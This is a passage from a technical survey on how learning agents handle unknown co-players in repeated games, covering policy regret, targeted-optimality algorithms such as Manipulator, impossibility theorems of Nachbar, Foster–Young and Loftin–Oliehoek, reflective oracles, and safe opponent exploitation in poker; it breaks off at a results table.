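The first deal still loses 0.30 on average, but it tests the seller. The seller honours it with probability 0.54. If that happens, the probability that the seller is reliable rises from 40% to 67%, and a second deal is worth +0.72. If the seller cheats, the buyer walks away. The chance of a second deal therefore adds 0.54 × 0.72 = 0.39, so the whole plan is worth +0.09.

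A probe is worth more when more deals remain. With ten possible deals, a buyer that trades until the seller first cheats can expect +2.77. It could do better by sometimes forgiving a cheat. For example, after five honest deals and one cheat, the seller is still 83% likely to be reliable, and the next deal is worth about +1.17.

Probing is less attractive when sellers may leave. In the two-deal example, it loses money if the seller is less than 77% likely to stay for the second deal. It also takes longer to pay off in a more hostile market. If 30% of sellers were reliable, 30% erratic and 40% hostile, a probe would be worthwhile with four possible deals but not with three. An expected-value buyer has to plan over the whole relationship to recognize when a probe is worthwhile. If it considered only the next deal, it would decline every time in both markets, just like a maximin buyer.

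Testing an unknown co-player can also do permanent damage. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) describes two possible opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever (a strategy known as grim trigger). The other cooperates until the agent first *cooperates* and then defects forever. Whatever the agent does in the first round, one of these opponents would defect forever after, so no policy is best against both. Powers and colleagues therefore compare an agent only with the best it could still achieve after an initial period of exploration. An agent can meet this standard, but it may still have permanently lost its opponent's cooperation while exploring.

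### Regret against someone who reacts

When two players meet many times, researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its external regret. This is how much more the agent would have earned by always playing the best single action, if the co-player's actions had stayed the same. Some algorithms can bring the average external regret per round down to zero against any co-player.

This guarantee can reward bad decisions. Suppose a buyer and a seller deal every week, and each can be fair or cheat. Each earns 3 if both are fair and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 4 and the other earns 0. The seller plays tit-for-tat. A buyer who is always fair earns 3 a week but has an external regret of 1 a week, because cheating against the same fair deliveries would have earned 4. A buyer who always cheats earns only 1 a week after the first week, yet has no external regret, because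 being fair to a cheating seller would have earned 0.

The mistake is to hold the seller's past actions fixed. If the fair buyer had cheated, the fair deliveries would have stopped. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to correct this. Write aₜ and bₜ for what the ego agent and the co-player did in round t, and u for the ego agent's payoff. Then

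external regret = max over y of Σₜ [u(y, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

policy regret = max over y of Σₜ [u(y, bₜ(y)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where bₜ(y) is what the co-player would have done in round t if the ego agent had played y from the start. By this measure the fair buyer has no regret, and the cheating buyer has a regret of about 2 a week.

Arora and colleagues also showed how an algorithm could keep external regret, the older measure, low by making its alternatives worse. If some action always provokes the co-player into making every option equally bad in the next round, an algorithm that keeps repeating that action has almost no external regret.

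No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every co-player with an unlimited memory, since such a co-player could punish the agent's first move forever. But if the co-player remembers only the last m rounds, the agent can repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and learn from the block's average payoff. The first m rounds of a block still reflect the agent's earlier actions, but the rest show how the co-player responds to the current one. With a fixed set of actions, total policy regret then grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T rounds, so halving the guaranteed regret per round takes eight times as many rounds.

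### The 2026 results

Policy regret as defined above compares the agent only with policies that repeat one action. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines Repeated Policy Regret, which compares the agent with strategies that respond to the history and may change over time. When two tit-for-tat players meet in the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player's external regret grows by 0.4 every round. Their Repeated Policy Regret never exceeds 0.4 in total, which is what a player could gain by defecting in the final round.

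Liu and colleagues proved that low regret of this kind is possible only if the comparison strategy does not change too quickly and neither it nor the co-players have perfect memories. They model forgetting with a number γ between 0 and 1. If the last k rounds are held fixed, changing anything earlier can multiply or divide an action's probability by at most 1/(1 − γ^(k+1)).

This can be very restrictive. One of their algorithms simplifies the problem by considering a change of strategy in only one round at a time, and its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. When k is zero, a co-player that cooperates half the time after one history must then cooperate between 44% and 56% of the time after every other history. Tit-for-tat reacts much more strongly, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Another algorithm allows stronger reactions, but the co-player must have a fixed memory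 length, sometimes try every action and change its strategy only slowly. A tit-for-tat player that makes occasional mistakes would qualify.

Liu and colleagues tested the one-round-at-a-time method on Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 1 each if both go for the stag and 0.5 each if both go for a hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. The game is in equilibrium when both hunt stag or both hunt hare, but stag is the better choice for a hunter only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to choose it too. In 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, minimising the new regret led the players to the better equilibrium more often. But both players used the same algorithm, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how the method would do with a stranger.

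*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) covers games in which the agent sees only part of the state. Among the models of the world and the opponent that fit the data so far, the algorithm picks the one with the highest possible payoff and plays the best policy for it. It keeps to that policy for a while, but stops early if the data contradict the model. Its policy regret over T episodes grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and Arora proved that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general.

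The proof assumes that the opponent remembers a limited number of episodes and responds to the agent's policy by a fixed rule. The response must vary smoothly with the policy, so that a tiny change can't turn an honest opponent hostile. A short run of observations must also reveal enough about what is happening in the game. Even then, the result applies to many episodes against the same opponent, but in an open environment a stranger may leave after two episodes.

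### A best response with a safety net

An agent doesn't have to follow the same rule against everyone. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three criteria for a learning algorithm in a two-player repeated game:

- **Targeted optimality:** against any co-player in a chosen target class, its average payoff is within a small margin ε of what the best response would earn.
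- **Compatibility:** when it plays a copy of itself, it earns at least as much, within ε, as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
- **Safety:** against anyone at all, its average payoff is no more than ε below its security level.

The algorithm has to achieve all this with high probability after a reasonably short learning period. But averages can hide early losses. A buyer that loses 3 to a cheat and then stops trading needs 300 rounds to bring its average payoff within 0.01 of its security level.

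Powers and Shoham's first algorithm targeted co-players that choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) extended the target class to co-players whose actions depend on the last k rounds, such as tit-for-tat, for which k = 1. The new algorithm, Manipulator, works roughly as follows.

1. It begins by offering a deal that gives the co-player more than its security level. If the co-player doesn't go along, Manipulator punishes it by holding it to its security level until it does. Manipulator also mixes its actions enough to see how the co-player reacts to each of them.
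2. It counts what the co-player does after each possible history of k rounds. If the counts fit a fixed strategy with that memory, Manipulator switches to the best response.
3. If they don't fit, it continues to offer the deal as long as the deal is paying off. Otherwise it plays a best response to the co-player's past actions.
4. If its average payoff falls below its security level, it plays maximin.

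The best response in step 2 provides targeted optimality, and the check in step 4 provides safety. The deal provides compatibility, since two copies can settle on an outcome good for both.

Powers and Shoham tested Manipulator against other algorithms in many types of game. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted. Manipulator did best in nearly every type of game and earned more than any other algorithm when playing itself. It was weaker in highly competitive games such as matching pennies, where there is no deal to offer.

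The safety check matters even when the agent thinks it has understood its co-player. In *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, Chakraborty and Stone (2010) designed an algorithm that needs only an upper limit on the co-player's memory and infers the actual length from the co-player's behaviour. After publication they found that, against a co-player outside the target class, the algorithm could settle on a wrong model and earn less than its security level indefinitely. They fixed this by having it check its average payoff at intervals and play maximin for long enough to recover any shortfall. Such a check acts only after the agent has lost payoff, whereas restricted Nash responses, covered in a later section, limit the risk in advance.

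### What the target class assumes

Under these criteria, the designer chooses the target class and so has to guess what kinds of co-player the agent will meet. Powers and colleagues argue that such a guess is unavoidable, because no agent can learn to do well against arbitrarily complex opponents. Choosing a class is easier than choosing a prior because it doesn't require a probability for each type. But, as with a list of types, the agent may do poorly against any co-player the designer left out.

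A larger class of possible co-players is safer to assume but takes longer to learn about. With two actions per player, there are four possible histories of one round and over a million of ten rounds. A seller that cheats after ten honest deals in a row could therefore belong to the class but be far too complicated to learn about in practice. In later tests with memory-based algorithms, Powers and colleagues assumed a memory of one round. Allowing for two rounds improved the results slightly but made training take much longer.

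The class also has to exclude co-players that never forgive, or the standard has to allow for damage done while exploring. Chakraborty and Stone exclude them, so their guarantee doesn't apply to grim trigger. Excluding them is a strong assumption in a market where a seller may refuse to deal again with a buyer that once withheld payment.

A co-player can exploit an agent that insists on at least its security level. In the game of Chicken, each player can dare or yield. Each gets 0 if both dare and 2 if both yield. If only one dares, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The security level is 1, which a player can guarantee by yielding. A co-player that knows the agent will insist on at least this much can dare every time, collecting 4 and leaving the agent with 1. Powers and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that every algorithm that guarantees the security level has it.

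For an agent among strangers, though, Manipulator's biggest assumption is that both players know the full table of payoffs. It uses the co-player's payoffs to work out which deals the co-player would accept and how to punish a refusal, so the co-player's motive must already be known. The best response and the safety check use only the agent's own payoffs and the co-player's observed actions, so an agent that doesn't know what its co-player wants could keep both. But it would have to find out by trial and error which deals the co-player will accept.

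## When is it impossible to learn to predict or cooperate with others?

Every method so far relies on an assumption about the co-player, such as a list of types, a target class of opponents or a limit on its memory. An agent that could learn to predict anyone with almost no assumptions would be more useful among strangers. The main obstacle is that the co-player may be learning too, so each player may be trying to predict behaviour that changes in response to its own.

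### A grain of truth

The most encouraging result comes from Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. They proved that players who have never agreed on a plan will end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium if four conditions hold:

- They play the same game forever, and each sees what the others do in every round.
- Each player knows its own payoffs, though it need not know anyone else's.
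- Each has a prior belief about the others' policies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to it, discounting later payoffs.
- Each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others are actually using.

The last condition is called the grain of truth. When it holds, the players eventually predict the course of play almost as well as if they knew one another's policies. From some round on, they behave much as they would in an equilibrium where no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing policy.

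A simple case shows why a grain is enough. Suppose a seller follows a rule with no randomness, and the buyer gives that rule a prior probability of one in a million. The probability that the buyer's prior assigns to all the seller's actions so far can never fall below one in a million, because the true rule alone contributes that much. But this probability at least halves each time the seller does something the buyer thought no more than 50% likely. Twenty halvings would take it below one in a million, so this can happen at most 19 times, however long they trade.

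The equilibrium they reach may still be a poor one, like the no-trade equilibrium in the trading game.

A grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some probability to the other's actual policy, is also hard to guarantee when both players choose best responses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a case where it holds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player thinks the other will cooperate until some round t, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The value of t is unknown and may be infinite. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This policy is also one that each player considers possible, so the grain of truth holds. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

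Adding tit-for-tat to the list breaks this arrangement, because the best response may then be a strategy that isn't on the list. For example, a player might want to cooperate again after a defection, in case the other player forgives.

### Best responses that nobody expected

No list can cover every possible co-player. For any rule that predicts a co-player's next action, there is a co-player that always takes an action to which the rule gives a lower probability. With two actions, the rule's probabilities are then wrong by at least one half in every round. Nachbar (1996) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that the policies missing from the list can be the ones that rational players would choose, so the problem is not limited to bizarre co-players.

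The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose each player thinks the other either always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round.

After the first round, the matcher's best guess is that the other player will repeat its first choice, so one optimal policy is to copy that choice in every later round. The other player can likewise keep playing the opposite of the matcher's first choice. Neither policy is on the list.

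If both players start with heads, the matcher wins the first round. The other player then switches to tails while the matcher keeps showing heads, so the matcher loses every later round. After seeing heads and then tails, the matcher rules out "always heads" and "always tails" and concludes that its opponent is tossing a coin. Heads and tails look equally good against a coin toss, so the matcher has no reason to change and can go on losing forever.

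Nachbar proved that adding more policies doesn't remove the problem if the list is "neutral", which roughly means that nobody has tailored it to a particular equilibrium. Both players' lists must follow the same criteria. If a list contains a policy, it must also contain simple variants of it, such as the policy with heads and tails swapped. A list that contains random policies must also contain deterministic versions of them.

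For any deterministic policy the matcher uses, an opponent can win every round by working out what the matcher will do and showing the other side. The matcher's policy can be optimal only if the matcher is so sure it won't meet this opponent that it could never learn to predict the opponent's moves. But the opponent's policy is only a slight variation on the matcher's, so a neutral list that includes the matcher's policy also includes the opponent's. Therefore, either the best responses are missing from the list, or the players can't learn to predict everything on it. A longer list doesn't solve this, because it makes the best responses more complicated.

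This impossibility result holds in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the coordination game known as battle of the sexes, no matter how patient the players are. It also holds for sufficiently impatient players in any two-player game where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives. Nachbar (2003) later extended the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*.

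Nachbar's theorem shows that cautious beliefs can't guarantee successful learning, but it doesn't imply that learning will usually fail. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, and that players only need to be able to learn the policies on the list that would be optimal to play. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games Nachbar considered, including coordination games, so the outlook is better for potential partners than for rivals.

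Poor prediction can also be hard to notice. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the other chooses its actions with fixed probabilities, estimates these from past frequencies and plays a best response. In matching pennies, both players' long-run frequencies approach 50% heads, as in equilibrium. But typically neither player is randomising, and the sequence of play contains patterns that both miss.

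### Two rational players with private payoffs

Nachbar's players know each other's payoffs, which strangers don't. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young studied players who know only their own payoffs and can use any method, Bayesian or not, to learn from observed actions. In their version of matching pennies, the players compete for prizes such as an ice cream or a milkshake, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

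A simpler version gives the matcher 1 + w instead of 1 when both coins are heads. The number w is a small amount, positive or negative, that is drawn at random before the first round and known only to the matcher. If the matcher thinks the other player will show heads with probability p, then

value of heads = p(1 + w) − (1 − p)

value of tails = (1 − p) − p.

These are equal only if w = 2/p − 4. For example, if w = 0.1, the matcher is indifferent only when p = 2/4.1, or about 0.488. The other player has a similar private number. If both players care only about the current round, the argument is as follows.

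1. Suppose both players predict each other accurately. If the matcher is certain to show heads, the other player will foresee this and show tails. But the matcher would foresee that and show tails instead. Every other pair of certain choices fails in the same way, so at least one player must be randomising.
2. A rational player randomises only if both choices are worth exactly the same to it. If one is even slightly better, the player takes it every time. The matcher therefore randomises only if w = 2/p − 4.
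3. The prediction p depends on the history of play and on what the matcher believed at the start. It doesn't depend on w, which carries no information about the other player. There are only finitely many possible histories of each length, so anyone who knew the matcher's learning rule could write out all its possible predictions as a numbered list. Each prediction makes the matcher indifferent at just one value of w, so those values form a numbered list too.
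4. A random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting a number on such a list. The same is true of the other player's private number. So, with probability one, neither player ever randomises, and at least one of them predicts badly in every round.

Patient players are harder to analyse because they can influence each other through threats and promises that involve no randomness. Foster and Young proved that the result still holds for them if they discount the future at least a little. The result covers every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all use every action, if the private differences in payoffs are small enough. With probability one, some player never learns to predict, in that the average squared error of its forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. Play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium either.

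This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem because the players here lack a grain of truth. A player might know exactly how private payoffs vary and correctly expect a randomly chosen opponent to show heads about half the time. But its actual opponent has particular payoffs that make it certain to show one side, so the player's prediction is wrong for almost every individual opponent.

The result relies on conflict between the players. A seller that clearly prefers repeat custom to a quick profit will still be honest if its payoffs change slightly, and a buyer can learn to expect this honesty. But if a stranger's payoffs could be anything, there is always some chance that the game will resemble matching pennies. Foster and Young showed that when payoffs vary according to a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, any finite game has a positive probability of this kind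 of failure.

### Players that share an oracle

Leike and colleagues looked for a large class of policies that contains its own best responses. A Bayesian player that gave every policy in the class a positive probability would then have a best response also in the class, so such players would always have a grain of truth about one another.

A player typically can't learn to predict others by considering every computer program they might be running, because this would take more computing power than any program has. And if two programs try to predict each other by running each other, neither will ever finish.

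Leike and colleagues avoided this regress with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program will output 1 with probability above p. The oracle returns yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. The query may be about a program that itself uses the oracle, including the one making the query.

The oracle avoids paradox by answering some queries at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any answer the oracle always gave would be false, so it answers yes with a probability of 50%. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and at that threshold either answer is allowed.

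A player can use the same oracle to find a best response. Suppose it has to choose between actions a and b, whose long-run values given its beliefs are V(a) and V(b), on a scale from 0 to 1. It specifies a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2

and asks whether this is above one half. It plays a if the answer is yes and b if it is no. When the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and so the player randomises. This procedure needs only a program and the oracle, so the best response belongs to the class of policies that programs can carry out with the oracle's help. The class also contains every policy that an ordinary program can carry out.

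Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the class because the class isn't neutral. It includes random policies that no deterministic policy in the class can imitate. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the payoffs have to be computable, so they can't be drawn from a continuous range. The oracle can also shift a player's beliefs so that heads and tails have exactly equal value, which has zero probability in Foster and Young's setting.

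The 2016 paper also covers players that don't know which game they are in, or even that another player exists. Bayesian players can then get stuck in a poor strategy. In one example of matching pennies, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever while its opponent always shows heads, so the matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds. Both could do better, but each believes that changing its routine would very probably leave it with nothing forever, so neither tries a change and learns otherwise.

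Thompson sampling fixes this by making the players experiment. From time to time, a player picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. If everyone does this, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response approaches one. However, this standard compares the player with the best it could still do from its current position, so a player that ruined itself by experimenting could meet it.

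*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) is an expanded version of this work. It adds less on unknown games than its title suggests, since it relies on the same Thompson sampling argument, but it extends the oracle to any finite number of actions and to players with different sets of actions. Its main new result is the first full proof that, in known repeated games, players using the oracle meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. These players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

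None of this is a practical method, because a reflective oracle is at best limit-computable. A program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, but a player that has to act in round 50 would not know how close its latest guess was. The convergence theorems also don't limit how long convergence takes.

All the players also have to use the same reflective oracle, but there are many possible ones, and they can break ties differently. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Strangers have no obvious way to choose the same oracle. In effect, the players would need a shared convention before they met, which research on ad hoc teamwork tries to do without.

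### The partner who almost cooperates

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every partner that adapts, even when those partners are willing to cooperate.

The argument holds in a game where an agent and its partner each choose one of three radio channels each round. The agent earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. It knows these payoffs but not how its partner will behave.

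Partners that never forgive, such as grim trigger, could make the task impossible from the first move, so Loftin and Oliehoek consider only partners they call open-ended. If the agent commits to one channel for good with such a partner, its average payoff approaches a value that depends only on the channel, not on what happened before. In this example, at least one channel has a value of 1, so the agent can always achieve full cooperation by committing to that channel. They measure failure by what is essentially the agent's long-run policy regret per round.

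Suppose first that the agent's algorithm always settles on a channel eventually. A partner that knows the algorithm can choose channels at random and calculate a round by which the agent will almost certainly have settled. When the partner chooses at random, there must be at least one channel, C, that the agent settles on with a probability of no more than one-third. After the calculated round, the partner plays C whenever the agent played C in the previous round, and otherwise continues to choose at random.

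If the agent has settled on C, it earns 1 per round. If it has settled on another channel, it earns one-third, and nothing it sees suggests that C would be better. Its expected long-run payoff is therefore at most about

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9,

although it could have earned 1 by staying on C.

Now suppose the agent never stops exploring. Each time it switches channels, the partner calculates how long the agent is likely to stay. The partner chooses at random for that long and joins the agent only if it stays longer. Any channel would have earned the agent 1 if it had stayed long enough, but it nearly always leaves too early and earns an average of about one-third. Longer trials don't help, because the partner extends its waiting time to match. The partner can keep the total chance that the agent ever stays longer than predicted as small as it likes, by making each prediction safer than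 the one before.

If an algorithm settles in some runs and keeps exploring in others, the partner uses whichever of the two tricks makes the agent lose more. Loftin and Oliehoek showed that with N channels, the agent must lose at least ½((N − 2)/N)² per round, minus an arbitrarily small margin. This bound is about 0.06 with three channels and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches one half as the number of channels grows. Excluding the effects of any permanent damage the agent did while exploring doesn't improve the bound.

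This partner is peculiar because it uses detailed knowledge of the agent's algorithm to avoid cooperating. If it shared the agent's goal, it would be hurting itself. But a hostile co-player might behave this way, especially if the agent's code were public.

More ordinary learners are open-ended too. For example, if the agent has used channel 1 for 1,000 rounds and then switches to channel 2, a partner using fictitious play would take about 1,000 rounds to follow. But cooperating with that partner is easy, since the agent can pick any channel and stay on it. The theorem shows that no single algorithm works with every open-ended partner, but it does not rule out success with the partners an agent is likely to meet.

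The partner in this argument may also be impossible to implement as a computer program, because its calculation might never finish if the agent may or may not settle. It is an open question whether some computable algorithm could learn to cooperate with every computable, open-ended partner.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner adapts only for good reasons. One version, computational rationality, requires the partner's policy to be the simplest best response to its beliefs about the agent. A partner that is sure the agent will always use channel 1 has no reason to prepare an elaborate punishment for using channel 2. If the partner thinks the agent might use either channel, a policy that adapts is worth the extra complexity.

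Like the interactive POMDP, the other version limits how many levels deep the partner reasons, but here the limit is an assumption about the partner and not just a way to save computation. Level-0 partners use fixed policies, and partners at higher levels can adapt. Either version might exclude the evasive partner while allowing partners that learn. Loftin and Oliehoek left finding an algorithm that succeeds under these assumptions to future work.

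### Facing a narrower range of co-players

An agent can do much better if it can rule out the most difficult co-players. Suppose it knows that its partner in the channel game always responds to a new choice within 100 rounds, whatever happened earlier. It can then test each channel in a block of 200 rounds, as in the block method for limiting policy regret, and almost certainly settle on a good one after 600 rounds.

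Existing algorithms use the same idea, and some work even if the waiting time slowly increases. Loftin and Oliehoek cite one that works if the waiting time grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. Fictitious play is outside that limit because the time it takes to switch actions can grow in proportion to the number of rounds already played.

The three types of seller in the trading game are even easier to learn to predict. Each honours deals with a fixed probability, whatever the buyer does, so the buyer can't make its list of types out of date by learning. The impossibility results become relevant when sellers also learn about buyers.

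An agent may also do reasonably well without predicting its co-player. In ordinary matching pennies, a player that tosses a fair coin every round earns an average of 0, its security level, against any opponent. Tossing the coin protects the player from exploitation but gives up the chance to win more against a predictable opponent.

In an open environment, lack of time may limit an agent more than any of these theorems, which all concern the long run. An agent can't test three channels for 600 rounds if its partner leaves after ten, so it has to rely mostly on what it knew about likely partners before they met.

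## How can an agent adapt to others without being exploited?

An agent that meets the same stranger often enough usually learns something about how the stranger plays. To benefit from this knowledge, the agent has to move away from its safest policy, which gives the stranger a chance to exploit it.

### What a model is worth

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner of each round takes 1 point from the loser. The equilibrium policy is to choose each move at random a third of the time, which guarantees an average of 0, the security level. Suppose the agent models its opponent as playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the model is right, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round. But always playing paper loses 1 point per round to an opponent that always plays scissors.

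The model may be wrong because the agent has seen too few rounds or because the opponent has changed. The opponent may also have misled the agent deliberately, by playing too much rock until the agent commits to paper and then switching to scissors. At constant stakes, the opponent loses a lot by doing this, an average of 1 every four rounds. If the stakes rise later, as they did with the patient cheat, those losses are much smaller relative to what it can win. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, say existing exploitation methods are often vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive opponents.

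If the agent will accept a worst-case loss of at most 0.2 per round, it could play "always paper" a fifth of the time and the equilibrium strategy the rest of the time, but another mix does twice as well.

| Policy | Rock, paper, scissors | Against the model | Against all rock | Against all paper | Against all scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0, 1, 0 | +0.25 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
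| Diluted paper | 4/15, 7/15, 4/15 | +0.05 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Better mix | 1/3, 8/15, 2/15 | +0.10 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Diluted paper is vulnerable only to scissors. The better mix plays scissors less often, because scissors does badly against an opponent that favours rock, and this makes it vulnerable to paper too. But the opponent can make only one move per round, so the worst case is still a loss of 0.2.

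### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) shows how to compute such policies in much larger games. The method modifies the game so that the opponent must follow the agent's model of it with probability p and otherwise plays freely, without the agent knowing which is happening. A restricted Nash response is the agent's policy in an equilibrium of this modified game. It is a best response to the mixture of the model and the free play, while the free play is a best response to the agent. With p = 0 this gives an ordinary equilibrium policy, and with p = 1 it gives a best response to the model.

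For any p above 0, no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the free opponent does as much damage as it can. The agent's payoff in the modified game is therefore

p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (security level − exploitability).

The agent chooses the policy that maximises this sum. Any policy that earns more against the model must therefore be more exploitable, because otherwise its sum would be larger.

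In the rock-paper-scissors example, the restricted response is the equilibrium policy when p is below 2/3 and always paper when p is above 8/9. Between those values, it plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third, which earns 0.17 and risks 0.33. Compared with always playing paper, this mix earns two-thirds as much and risks a third as much. At p = 2/3, several policies tie, including the better mix in the table.

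Johanson and colleagues tested the idea in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They computed the policies on a simplified version of the game and built their models from the recorded play of other poker programs, typically over five million hands. One of these programs, A60, was a failed experiment with serious weaknesses. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player that folds every hand loses 750.

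| Policy | Against A60 | Against the seven other programs | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 to −305 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | −45 to +63 | +78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | +93 | 0 to +123 | +56 |

The best responses to the other programs all lost to A60, although A60 was weak. Even a small error in the model could matter. Two of the programs differed only in how long their designers had run the same algorithm. The best response to the first won 75 from the second, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response to the second. With restricted responses, the equivalent drop was only from 111 to 105.

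The researchers then tested an adaptive player that chose among four counter-strategies during a 1,000-hand match. Against two programs that had not been used to build the counter-strategies, the player won more than the approximate equilibrium did when its four options were restricted responses, but it did poorly when they were best responses.

Full-scale games are often too large to solve in advance, so programs look only a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, adapted restricted responses to this kind of search. Earlier versions assumed the opponent would play perfectly after the point where the search stopped. Milec and colleagues used the opponent model beyond that point too, which more than doubled winnings against opponents whose mistakes came there. But they assumed the model was already available, and an agent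 among strangers has to build one while playing.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A policy that risks 0.2 per round could lose 200 over 1,000 rounds. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) presents methods that sometimes exploit an opponent without lowering the agent's guaranteed average payoff for the whole match. The agent tracks its gains from the opponent's mistakes and risks no more than what remains of them.

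Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that an opponent makes such a mistake, or "gift", when its strategy is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium policies. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the equilibrium policy averages 0 against every strategy. An opponent that plays rock half the time has a weakness, but the agent can't exploit it without risking its guaranteed average of 0.

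Now suppose the opponent can also pass, which costs it 0.5. Passing is a gift, since any other move would have broken even against the equilibrium policy. After each round, the agent updates its account k by the rule

new k = old k + u(σ, b) − v,

where v is its security level and u(σ, b) is the average payoff of its policy σ against the opponent's actual move b.

If the opponent passes in the first round, k rises from 0 to 0.5, so in the second round the agent can use any policy with an exploitability of up to 0.5. The best such policy against the rock-heavy model plays paper three-quarters of the time and rock one-quarter, which would earn about 0.19. If the opponent plays scissors, the agent loses 0.5 on average and k returns to 0. If the opponent plays rock, the agent gains 0.75 on average and k rises to 1.25.

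The rule uses the average payoff of σ so that the agent doesn't mistake luck for a gift. Suppose an agent played equilibrium in one round and risked any actual winnings by playing paper in the next, where its opponent played scissors. A third of the time, the agent would win 1 in the first round and lose it in the second. A third of the time, it would lose 1 in the first round and have nothing to risk, and otherwise it would draw. Its expected total over the two rounds would be −1/3, below the security level.

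According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that no method could exploit opponents without endangering the guarantee, then disproved this themselves. But the method needs an exact equilibrium, and large games usually have only approximate ones. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst case of the agent's original policy. Ge, Xu and colleagues use a similar standard, under which adapting must not make the agent more exploitable. Both standards are practical for large games, but if the original policy has a serious weakness, the adapted policy may have one too and still count as safe.

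### Exploiting more as the evidence grows

The suitable value of p for a restricted response depends on how much the agent knows. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026) presents a method that adjusts p during play in small poker games.

1. The agent starts with an approximate equilibrium policy. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in each of 12 kinds of situation.
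2. It puts a confidence interval around each frequency, and treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. Under the paper's assumptions about sampling, a fixed opponent has at most a 5% chance of causing even one false alarm during a match.
3. It builds a cautious model in which the opponent departs from equilibrium only as far as the nearer end of each interval.
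4. At set points in the match, it computes restricted responses to this model. It can raise p by up to two steps at a time, on a scale from 0 to 0.9.
5. Before using a new policy, it searches the whole game for the reply that would hurt that policy most. If the loss exceeds a fixed budget, it rejects the policy.

The fifth step doesn't use the opponent model, so a false or planted model can reduce the agent's gains but can't push the average loss per hand beyond the budget.

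The main test used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Half of the 24 scripted opponents played the equilibrium except for one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly from it everywhere. Li and Huang ran ten matches of 800 hands against each opponent and measured gains over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain per hand | Highest exploitability of any policy used |
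|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
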